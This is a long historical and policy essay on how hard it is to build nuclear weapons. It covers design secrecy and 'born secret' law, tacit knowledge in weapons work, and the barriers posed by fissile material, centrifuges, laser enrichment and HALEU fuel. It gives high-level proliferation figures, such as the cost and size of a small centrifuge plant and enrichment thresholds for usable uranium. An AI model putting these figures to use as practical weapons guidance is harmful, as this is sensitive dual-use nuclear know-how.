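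One chapter included a simplified description of an idea behind the Nagasaki bomb that the government kept secret until 1951. Officials were alarmed and suspected a leak. One asked how the group knew a particular technical term, and its leader, William Stephens, answered that the term was in Webster's dictionary. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, still suspected that the group had tested its guesses in conversation with former Los Alamos physicists. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Livermore's rule on written communication would later prevent people from testing guesses in this way.

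The authors eventually dropped the offending section, and almost nobody noticed the book when it came out in late 1948. The Pennsylvania seminar is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment because its members worked out a general idea and did not attempt a full design. But it shows how quickly competent physicists could get that far from public hints.

The largest official release of nuclear information came with Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the programme as a Cold War effort to win "hearts and minds" by spreading peaceful nuclear technology. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, the American delegation gave eight volumes of reactor blueprints and other technical information to the conference president, Homi Bhabha of India.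 The press report *Industrial Use of Atom* described the delegates as "startled". The United States also signed agreements with dozens of countries, trained their scientists and engineers, and donated technical libraries.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, described the policy in its *12th report* as releasing "all possible information on peaceful applications" while tightly guarding information on military uses. The two are easier to separate for weapon design than for the production of fissile material, since a power reactor produces plutonium whether or not its owner wants a bomb. Atoms for Peace therefore probably taught other countries more about reactors, including much of the plutonium route, than about weapons. Nautilus says that the Livermore team also benefited from it.

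### Restricted Data and two challenges to it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default by creating the category of Restricted Data. In most other fields, US government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. As defined in the 1954 version of the Act, Restricted Data covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of such material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. D'Agostino (2021) writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the reasoning is that the bomb is so singular a threat that keeping it secret requires a special legal construction.

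Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it, even if its author has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Dobson and his colleagues received security clearances, even though the experiment's rules barred them from secret information, because their own design became Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down. The Federation of American Scientists calls the policy "constitutionally questionable" and says the government last used it to classify privately generated information in 2001.

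Few people tested the law before the 1970s. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb from public information. He wanted to show that the country needed stronger controls on plutonium. According to Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, he wrote the paper for an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He got an A, and he and Dyson took the story to the press.

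The story became more dramatic as people retold it. Time later reported that the government had classified the paper and that Pakistani agents had tried to kidnap its author. In Lange's milder version, French and Pakistani callers asked for a copy and Phillips refused. Lange also says that Phillips filled an important gap with a shrewd guess, and that people at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work. Wellerstein thinks that Phillips had no good reason to be confident in his design, and that the Livermore design had the same weakness. Phillips's evidence is weaker still, because no weapon designers reviewed his work, and a grade in an arms control seminar is no substitute for their review. He did show that a student could find enough public information to make the question hard to dismiss.

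Phillips and other students who attempted the same thing agreed not to publish their designs, but Howard Morland tried to publish his account of the hydrogen bomb. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes him as a journalist and anti-nuclear activist with little training in physics who worked from interviews with scientists and public sources. In February 1979 his magazine, *The Progressive*, asked the Department of Energy to check the draft for technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government went to court.

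In March 1979, the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* stopped publication of the article, acknowledging that this was, to his knowledge, the first order of its kind against an American publication (Warren, 1979). He thought the article could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". But he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists and technicians.

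Warren gave the example of a French team working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s. The team overlooked an elementary point in its equations, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Being told the answer would have saved everyone that year. Warren also reasoned that if he wrongly stopped the article, a later court could repair the damage to the freedom of the press, but he feared that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

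The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the concepts did not appear in public literature. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Bethe had said that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secrets but that the hydrogen bomb did. This fits the Livermore team's view that a hydrogen bomb, unlike their own design, would need testing.

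The government gave up defending the order after other newspapers published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October 1979, and the article appeared in November. Wellerstein writes that the appeal judges had doubted that information could be called secret if its author had derived it from readily available sources, but they never ruled on the point. Warren had held that "communicating" Restricted Data includes publishing it, but national security statutes usually treat the two as different acts, according to an article in the New York Law Journal. More than 40 years later, no higher court has settled whether the government can enforce "born secret" against the press.

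### Does secrecy still buy time?

The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued in 1945 that secrecy could at best slow another country slightly, and would do serious harm to American science. An official who dealt with the Pennsylvania group said the War Department would prefer that potential enemies work the idea out for themselves. Warren made the same case in his opinion, writing that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but that time itself can be important. The two sides disagree about how long secrecy delays other countries and whether the delay justifies the harm.

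The Nth Country Experiment suggests that keeping fission weapon designs secret does little to delay a state with good physicists. Three physicists working part-time produced a design in three years. The Soviet and Chinese programmes took longer, and most of their effort went into fissile material. Since a government can work on the design and the material at the same time, keeping the design secret delays the bomb only if the design is finished last. Secrecy about production could delay it more, as it did in the Soviet case.

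Design secrecy may be more useful against a group that somehow obtained finished fissile material than against the states it was originally meant for. Such a group would not have to wait for plants to produce the material, so every month spent on the design would delay the weapon. It would probably also have fewer good physicists than a state.

Secrecy also protects test results, which give designers confidence that a weapon will work. Wellerstein considers that confidence the hardest part of weapon design since the Manhattan Project. A state without test results may manage a crude device, but it will find it harder to be sure that a weapon small enough for a missile will work reliably.

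The strongest practical argument against secrecy is that it is hard to enforce without revealing information. When Los Alamos reviewed the Pennsylvania manuscript in 1946, its director, Norris Bradbury, pointed out that the government could not request specific deletions without showing which guesses were correct. He recommended that the War Department make no comment. The government ignored that advice when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article. By suing, it told every reader that the article contained something important, and it still failed to block publication.

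Disclosure is also irreversible. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released, among much else, a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the country's fissile material stocks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that her successors were less open but could not retract what she had released. It also argues that nuclear secrets differ greatly in importance, and that some classified technical data has little policy or historical value. A good deal of information is already public, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* says that the material on the department's own history site has long been in any major university library.

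The department still guards the Nth Country reports closely. In 1995 it released part of the final report but withheld the bibliography, although every item in it was unclassified. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, found it difficult to object to the omission, even though he considered access to fissile material the most significant barrier and worked for an organisation that campaigns for openness. The 2025 release still omits the bibliography.

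A list of public documents can be worth keeping secret because choosing them was part of the work. Three physicists spent years sorting useful publications from useless ones, and their bibliography would save the next team some of that effort. Warren made a similar point about Morland, who had needed enough expertise to recognize relevant information and ask the right questions. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking how good the physicists' design was, and it similarly limits what anyone can openly test or report about AI models.

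## What do weapons builders know that documents do not convey?

James Frank told his Nth Country audiences that understanding was much harder to transfer than documents. He was answering a belief, common after 1945, that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. According to the National Security Archive, he granted that a "purloined set of official blueprints" might convey some basic facts. The experiment had just shown how far three physicists could get without blueprints or weapons experience, so it was an odd occasion for the remark. But their design had not been built, and Frank had helped develop a real warhead in the 1950s, for the Polaris submarine missile.

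Nearly thirty years later, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh, built a full argument on the same observation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

### Could the bomb be "uninvented"?

Most discussions of disarmament assume that nobody can uninvent the bomb. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of American scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the comparison holds for explicit knowledge, which survives as long as somebody keeps the documents.

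Tacit knowledge exists only in people. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly anyone can explain. Such skills decay without practice and can die out if nobody passes them on. If designing and making nuclear weapons depends on skills like these, a world that had closed its weapons laboratories two generations earlier would still have the documents but nobody who could fully use them. A state that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why it should be easier the second time.

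They do not claim that such a pause is likely. Their argument depends on weapons work requiring tacit knowledge, and they look for evidence of this in wartime Los Alamos, interviews with weapon designers, and other countries' programmes.

### The laboratory that was supposed to be small

Before Los Alamos opened, some leading physicists thought its work would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought it would be obvious how to make a bomb once there was enough fissile material. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that the theoretical problems might need "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, MacKenzie and Spinardi write, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, though some other histories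 give lower figures.

By early 1943 the planners had a good grasp of the nuclear physics, but they badly underestimated the engineering. They needed parts that nobody had made before, and the work drew on too many trades for a small group to do it. The laboratory hired an entomologist because it wanted people who were used to handling tiny samples. On one problem the physicists' own work was too formal and mathematical, and most of their real understanding came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British scientist with long experience in a field new to most of them.

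This is good evidence that nuclear physics was not enough, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. The worst shock came in 1944 from a property of reactor-made plutonium that nobody had yet measured, and a measurement can be written down. Some of the extra staff came to purify plutonium, which could have been done at Hanford. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that Los Alamos may have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the record suggests it also lacked tacit skill, but the historians who compiled that record were not trying to distinguish the two.

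### What the designers told their interviewers

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all from Los Alamos and Livermore. They kept to unclassified matters and asked about the process of designing weapons, not the features of any particular weapon.

By then the designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but even these did not make their knowledge fully explicit. The interviewees said the programs only approximated what happens in an explosion and left out some of the physics. Designers corrected them against the results of past tests, and thought a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive power came within 25 per cent of it. Occasionally a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One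 had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

New designers learned by working with senior ones, who reviewed their proposals and rejected most of them. Even someone with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

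Specifications never covered every detail, so the workers who manufactured the weapons developed skills of their own to fill the gaps. When components picked up small nicks and scratches, the plants had to ask designers which ones mattered. Designers at Livermore were answering 150 to 200 such queries a month for each type of weapon. For one inspection task, no instrument the plants tried was as good as the human eye.

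The pause in testing between 1958 and 1961 gives some idea of what happens when part of this practice stops. Older interviewees remembered that people began to trust their calculations more, especially after some senior staff had left. When testing resumed, a test of the effects of ageing showed that the laboratories had seriously underestimated them, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. Designers still knew how to design a weapon, but three years without testing had made them overconfident, and a new test corrected the mistake.

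The designers had an interest in saying all this, because many of them opposed a permanent ban on testing and the claim that only experience with tests makes a good designer helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs, did not deny it either.

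A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced warheads, which pack a large explosion into a small weapon and leave little margin for error. The physics of larger, simpler weapons allows more error. The interviews are therefore strong evidence about what the United States needed to maintain its arsenal, but much weaker evidence about what a first bomb requires.

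The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, which began a longer trial of whether weapons builders' judgement can survive without it. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff, several of whom feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons they had never tested. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories trying to train new designers through simulated tests, and teams worrying about the effect of changing a single adhesive in an ageing weapon.

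However, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, new experimental facilities and supercomputers gave the laboratories a better understanding of the basic physics and helped them train a new generation. Senior managers still said that the stockpile's reliability ultimately rested on expert judgement. Laboratories can evidently preserve some of this judgement through other kinds of practice, but they can't fully check it without explosive tests.

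### Copying a bomb that had already worked

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of a working American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, but it could not copy the bomb quickly. When Yulii Khariton requested 70 people to staff the Soviet design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work. In 1948 the centre had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer because its scientists knew too little about production. The finished bomb was very close to the American one but not identical.

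Britain had documents and also more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principle, but nobody knew how several of the parts were made. In 1944 British planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone. The team also gave up on an exact copy, though its first reason for changing the design was safety, so the change was not simply a failure to reproduce the original.

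China received much less help with design than with its plants. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapon designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master it. The evidence about Pakistan comes from US officials and press reports, and is weaker than the evidence for the British and Soviet histories.

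Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but it chose to try new designs instead of repeating proven ones. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, all failed or disappointed. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats this as an excellent example of how little documents help people who have never built a weapon. But the results may reflect the risks of trying new designs more than the limits of documents.

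The record abroad, however, counts against a strong version of their theory, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. When they were writing, every other country's first test seemed to have succeeded. This doesn't refute a weaker version, because fissile material had cost these countries so much that they had every reason to spend heavily on making sure their first explosions worked. The successes show that a determined state can make up for its lack of experience by doing a great deal of work.

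Three of the next four nuclear states moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States, which took about seven years between its first tests of each. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step, building an atomic bomb. The Nth Country team saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without tests, but that is compatible with this inference, because each of these states already had an experienced design team and a test programme.

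None of these histories shows how much a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons program. Every country had to produce its own fissile material while it worked on the bomb, so nobody knows how long the bomb alone would have taken if the material had been available from the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore reject any claim that designing a nuclear weapon takes a particular number of months. Their objection also applies to the six-month figure that Sharon Squassoni cited for the simplest kind of device.

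### Fogbank

The United States later had trouble reproducing its own work. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. American plants made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US arsenal, began refurbishing the W76 in the 2000s, it needed a new supply.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The administration had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left. The auditors blamed the problem for $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

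Better record-keeping would have prevented part of this. But Los Alamos later explained that the original workers had not fully understood why their process worked. Even a complete record of what they knew would therefore have left something out.

Fogbank shows that even the country with the most experience can lose production knowledge within about a generation, and that it can get the knowledge back. The United States had advantages that a new nuclear state would lack, including money, surviving records and laboratories that had never closed. But its task was harder in one respect, because it wanted to match the original material closely in a warhead it could not test, while a state making its first weapon has no original to match.

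### How skills become easier to acquire

What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but a researcher today can buy a machine and learn to operate it. The same happened with particle accelerators. In the 1930s even an outstanding physicist in Washington hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the cyclotron, an early accelerator, to be sure of building one that worked. Companies now sell accelerators for industrial use. Once somebody has turned a skill into instructions, other people can learn it from a library or an AI model.

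Weapons programmes have benefited from this too. By the mid-1990s anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the US weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Better instruments can also reveal errors that once only an experienced worker would have noticed. But a machine still needs someone who can operate it and interpret its results. Iraq bought modern equipment from several Western countries and searched the scientific literature thoroughly, but MacKenzie and Spinardi say its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Libya bought equipment and incomplete plans from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Dennis questions whether anyone there could have used them.

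A new programme can also find skilled people outside the weapons laboratories. Civil nuclear industries train people to handle fissile material and predict how it behaves, and conventional arms industries teach other relevant skills. Dennis thinks India and Israel both drew on their civil programmes. A state may also hire someone with weapons experience, as Iran reportedly did with a former Soviet weapons scientist. Tacit knowledge is therefore a smaller obstacle for an industrial state, which already employs many people with related skills, than for one that has to train them first.

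The strongest objection to the idea of uninvention is that the best-documented programmes may all have been more ambitious than necessary. Their governments wanted a first bomb that would lead to better ones, and they spent accordingly. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, an article for *The Independent*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did this to some extent. They had no example of a minimal programme to study, so their evidence does not settle whether one would succeed.

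### A barrier or a delay?

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a state that has the resources, the time and a civil nuclear programme. It makes early failures more likely, raises costs and slows the work, so he calls it a "show slower" instead of a show-stopper. He relies heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi for his history, so his article is not much of an independent check on theirs. But their conclusion is closer to his than the word "uninvention" suggests. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, and hope that after a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much effort that other countries would notice in time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside removing materials and institutions and creating new forms of governance.

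The evidence suggests that a lack of practical knowledge delays a state with engineers, money and time rather than stopping it. The Soviet Union, Britain and China worked through their practical problems, and the United States recovered Fogbank. However, histories of successful programmes are bound to make the obstacle look surmountable, because a government that gave up left no test to study. A delay can also lead to failure if war, discovery by inspectors or a change of government ends the programme first.

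Inexperience probably causes the most delay in manufacturing and in the plants that produce fissile material. Designing a crude device on paper depends least on experience, as the Nth Country team showed. Making the device is harder because it requires working with unfamiliar materials and recognising when a part is good enough. Spies gave Soviet engineers some help with producing fissile material, but they still had to learn most of it through practice. Designing a compact missile warhead also takes experienced judgement, particularly if the state wants to rely on it without a test.

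The states that overcame these difficulties had large staffs as well as time. Khariton's 70 people were far too few, and Britain needed more than 1,000 for its weapons work even though some of them had already helped to build a bomb. A programme that could not recruit that many people would have to settle for something much simpler or hire experienced people.

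## Is making fissile material still the main barrier?

Producing fissile material took most of the money in the Manhattan Project and most of the effort in the Soviet and Chinese programmes. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, a Senate committee asked Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether the next country would find it as hard. The agency answered in *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977). Its advisers on the study included Henry DeWolf Smyth, who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, and Robert Selden, one of the three Nth Country physicists.

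### Why official assessments singled out material

The 1977 study made separate estimates for the weapon and its fissile material. To design and build the weapon, a state would need more than a dozen very competent people from several fields, about two years, and a few tens of millions of dollars. To make the material, it could build a small reactor and a reprocessing plant, which would yield enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. That would take about five years and cost several tens of millions of dollars.

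These two sums are much closer together than the Nth Country figures because the 1977 estimate for the weapon included the work of building it. So even on the official figures, material did not cost overwhelmingly more than weaponisation for a state that wanted only a weapon or two a year. But producing the material took more than twice as long as weaponisation, so it would usually determine when the first weapon was ready.

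The Office of Technology Assessment thought that success with the weapon itself would depend more on the particular people involved than on the country's technological base, but that this base would strongly affect the time, staff and money needed for the plants that make fissile material. A government can recruit a dozen skilled people much faster than it can build a chemical industry.

The Office of Technology Assessment (1993) judged that, in terms of cost, resources and the risk of discovery, obtaining fissile material was still "the greatest single obstacle most countries would face". It also found nuclear weapons more difficult and expensive to develop than chemical or biological ones. It estimated that a substantial chemical arsenal would cost tens of millions of dollars, while a nuclear programme would cost at least $200 million.

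The same assessment estimated that making fissile material or a complete weapon might cost a state many times more than buying it on the black market. This is why the collapse of the Soviet Union worried the Office of Technology Assessment so much, although it had no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled out a militarily significant quantity of fissile material.

Neither assessment treated the barrier as permanent. The 1977 study found that the technical and economic obstacles were declining as access to material spread, and that the decision to build a weapon was "increasingly a political one".

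### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The largest American wartime enrichment plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily. Each crossing enriches the gas so little that it has to make a great many, and the pumping takes enormous amounts of electricity. Wartime enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit, according to a summary of *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

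In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that only the largest and most highly developed countries could consider enriching uranium by diffusion, because the process was economical only on a very large scale. A less advanced state would have to make plutonium instead. About 40 countries already had at least one research or power reactor and the experience that came with it. India had taken the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor that was not under safeguards.

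Every state that had nuclear weapons by then had built plants specifically to produce the material, rather than diverting it from its power stations. The office still regarded commercial reprocessing as the strongest link between nuclear power and weapons, because a state that owned a reprocessing plant would also have a stock of separated plutonium. If it had already prepared the rest of the weapon in secret, it could seize the plutonium and have an explosive within days.

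The centrifuge plant was the only other type of enrichment plant that worried the office as much. Centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion, and a small plant can still be economical. The office thought that only technically advanced countries could develop centrifuges, but that less advanced ones could buy and run them. By 1993 it expected them to become more attractive to states that wanted weapons, partly because information about early designs was available and the plants were hard to detect.

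According to Milan, Kemp's figures show that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, it might have cost as little as $20 million.

Adjusting for American inflation makes it easier to compare this with the earlier estimates.

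| Date of estimate | What it covers | Original figure | In 1993 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 (Nth Country team) | Reactor and processing plants for plutonium | $60 million | About $260 million |
| 1977 | Small reactor and reprocessing plant | "Several tens of millions" | Roughly $70 million to $200 million |
| 1993 | Cheapest open route to one bomb a year | About $200 million | About $200 million |
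| 2014 | Small centrifuge plant | As little as $20 million | About $12 million |

The first three estimates are fairly close together, and the fourth is less than a tenth of the third. Part of that gap exists because $20 million is the lowest price for one plant and excludes what a whole programme would spend on developing the machines, mistakes and secrecy. If a state spent 10 to 20 times this minimum, the ratio that Iraq reached, it would pay $200 million to $400 million, which many governments could still afford.

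Established nuclear powers face much larger costs because their goals are more ambitious. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2026 that the National Nuclear Security Administration expects to spend about $140 billion through 2105 on three efforts to obtain enriched uranium for national security. The United States has known how to enrich uranium since 1945, so hardly any of that money can be for learning that enrichment is possible.

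### Kemp's case against controls on supply

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been a science adviser on non-proliferation at the State Department. For his article, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He explained the results in MIT News' *3 Questions*.

The United States began to restrict the spread of nuclear technology when the tools for making it were state of the art. But the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and its requirements have stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved a great deal. Kemp concludes that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and he finds that today's policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied.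 Kemp argues that if states can now make their own centrifuges in secret, institutions that focus on technology will be inadequate, and governments may have to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

States that developed a simple centrifuge by themselves took two years on average, whereas Pakistan took six years to complete a more complicated design based on stolen European plans. These estimates appear in an essay by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery of Reed College, who draws a more reassuring conclusion from them than Kemp does.

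Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* presents the spread of centrifuge technology as a success for non-proliferation. Pakistan gave up its own simpler centrifuge design for a more complex stolen one, and the states it later supplied had the same difficulties with it. Intelligence agencies could also trace their orders. North Korea, the apparent exception, used plutonium in its first test in 2006, so the centrifuge technology it received did not bring that test forward.

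Montgomery and Kemp agree that states which relied on imported designs did badly. Kemp infers that a state can do better by working alone, and that trade controls will not stop a state that does. Montgomery replies, in effect, that the states most eager for a bomb tend not to work alone. They look for shortcuts because they lack confidence in their own industry, often with good reason.

The two-year average can't settle this, because it comes from states that tried to build a simple machine themselves, some of them industrial countries such as Sweden and Italy. A state with weaker engineering might take much longer or fail. The average also covers only the time to develop a centrifuge. The state would still have to make many of them, build a plant, supply it with uranium and keep it running.

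Kemp accepts part of this objection. He told MIT News that states still "must know how to run a research and development program", and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed at this because of their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He adds that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. That is a reason to keep the controls, even if they would not have stopped a well-run programme.

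Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, welcomed the article but doubted that it would end the argument. He writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand has divided American experts since 1945. The evidence since then does not fully support either side. Nicholas Miller told McClatchy News that enrichment technology has become steadily harder to obtain since the 1970s, while Kemp claims that it has become easier to make. Both can be true, because exporters have tightened their rules while workshops everywhere have improved.

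North Korea is probably the best evidence for Kemp's argument among the states that caused most concern. It was poor and isolated, yet Montgomery thinks it was making its own centrifuge parts by about 2009. But it started from a foreign design and had decades of nuclear experience. Its success shows that a poor state can build centrifuges, but not that any poor state could do so in two years.

### Could lasers make plants smaller still?

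Laser enrichment uses light tuned to act on only one isotope of uranium. In principle, it could take a few steps where other methods take many. Analysts have worried for half a century that a laser enrichment plant could therefore be small and hard to find.

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that commercial laser enrichment plants would probably not be feasible before the late 1980s or early 1990s, and then only if developers solved several very difficult problems. By 1993 more than a dozen states without nuclear weapons were openly working on the technology, but the office still expected that it would need considerable development and that even advanced industrial countries would find an operating plant very difficult to build.

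American regulators licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012, but nobody built it. In 2025 Global Laser Enrichment applied for a licence to build one in Kentucky, after years of work by specialised staff with government backing. Researchers have demonstrated that the process works, and a company may soon show whether it is profitable, but nobody has shown publicly that a state can use it to make weapons material in secret.

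If laser enrichment succeeded commercially, other countries would learn that the method was worth pursuing, much as they learned in 1945 that a bomb was possible. But that would not give them the lasers or the people who know how to keep them working. The slow progress of well-funded developers suggests that a state in a hurry would do better with centrifuges.

### Reactor fuel of higher enrichment

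The dispute over new reactor fuel concerns material that governments would make openly and perhaps export. Several proposed small reactors need uranium enriched beyond the usual 5 per cent, in some cases to just under 20 per cent. The industry calls this fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. International rules treat uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent as material that a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon.

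That line is older than the IAEA. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, recounts that in 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to decide what it could safely export under Atoms for Peace. Los Alamos advised that uranium enriched to 10 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, the Commission's head of research recommended limiting how much each country could hold.

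The limit on quantity later disappeared, leaving only the 20 per cent limit on enrichment. For much of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union ignored that limit too, and supplied weapon-grade uranium to research reactors in about forty countries. They applied it again to new exports after India's test, and after the attacks of September 2001 they worked together to convert many of the old reactors to fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent.

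In June 2024 Kemp and four other specialists, including Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that the line was too high. They thought uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon without further enrichment. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a statement from the employer of one of the five, said this meant greater risks of terrorism and proliferation than the government and industry had acknowledged. The five wanted the weapons laboratories to assess the fuel and independent reviewers to check the result, because the Department of Energy would be judging a fuel it was promoting.

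The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, objected in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors had used such fuel for over 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. It accused the *Science* article of ignoring safeguards and the difficulty of weaponisation, which it called "even impossible for certain fuel types". It also objected to the claim, which *Science* had highlighted, that countries with this fuel would be "only days away from a bomb". It argued that any change to the 20 per cent threshold should come through the IAEA and not from the United States alone.

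The society is right that a material can be usable in principle without being easy to use, and the phrase about "days" assumes that a state has already done everything else. The society's best evidence, the record of research reactors, is less reassuring for power reactors, which need much more fuel. In 1954, officials treated limits on quantity as the important safeguard for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. A country with a fleet of the new reactors could hold far more of this uranium than those officials intended to allow.

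The technical question is hard to settle in public because anyone who could correct the article's calculations from experience would probably reveal Restricted Data by doing so. The society dismissed the calculations as approximations based on unclassified Manhattan Project-era formulas and said it would defer to the NNSA.

In January 2025 the head of the NNSA, Jill Hruby, replied to the warning in a letter in *Science*, which the agency published as Hruby (2025), *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. She said the NNSA was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. She also said that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of its fuel would all affect the risk. The industry pushed back against the proposed study, according to Maize, in *Nuclear industry,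 academics duel over HALEU and weapons*. IPFM expected the study to go ahead but was unsure whether Hruby's successor would be as open to the question after the change of administration that month.

Meanwhile, HALEU fuel remained scarce. Stein's *Why Billions for Uranium Enrichment Still Won't Deliver Nuclear Fuel*, written in January 2026 when the Department of Energy announced $2.7 billion in enrichment grants, attributes the problem to a commercial obstacle. The American company Centrus had already made HALEU at pilot scale in Ohio, but no buyer would promise to take enough to justify a large plant. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* reported that the government had conditionally committed fuel to a small Air Force reactor and a mission to Mars. The GAO found that supply might not meet even near-term demand.

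Widespread commercial use, which would spread the material to many countries, is therefore still a projection. Governments have time to set rules on quantity and enrichment before they export large amounts.

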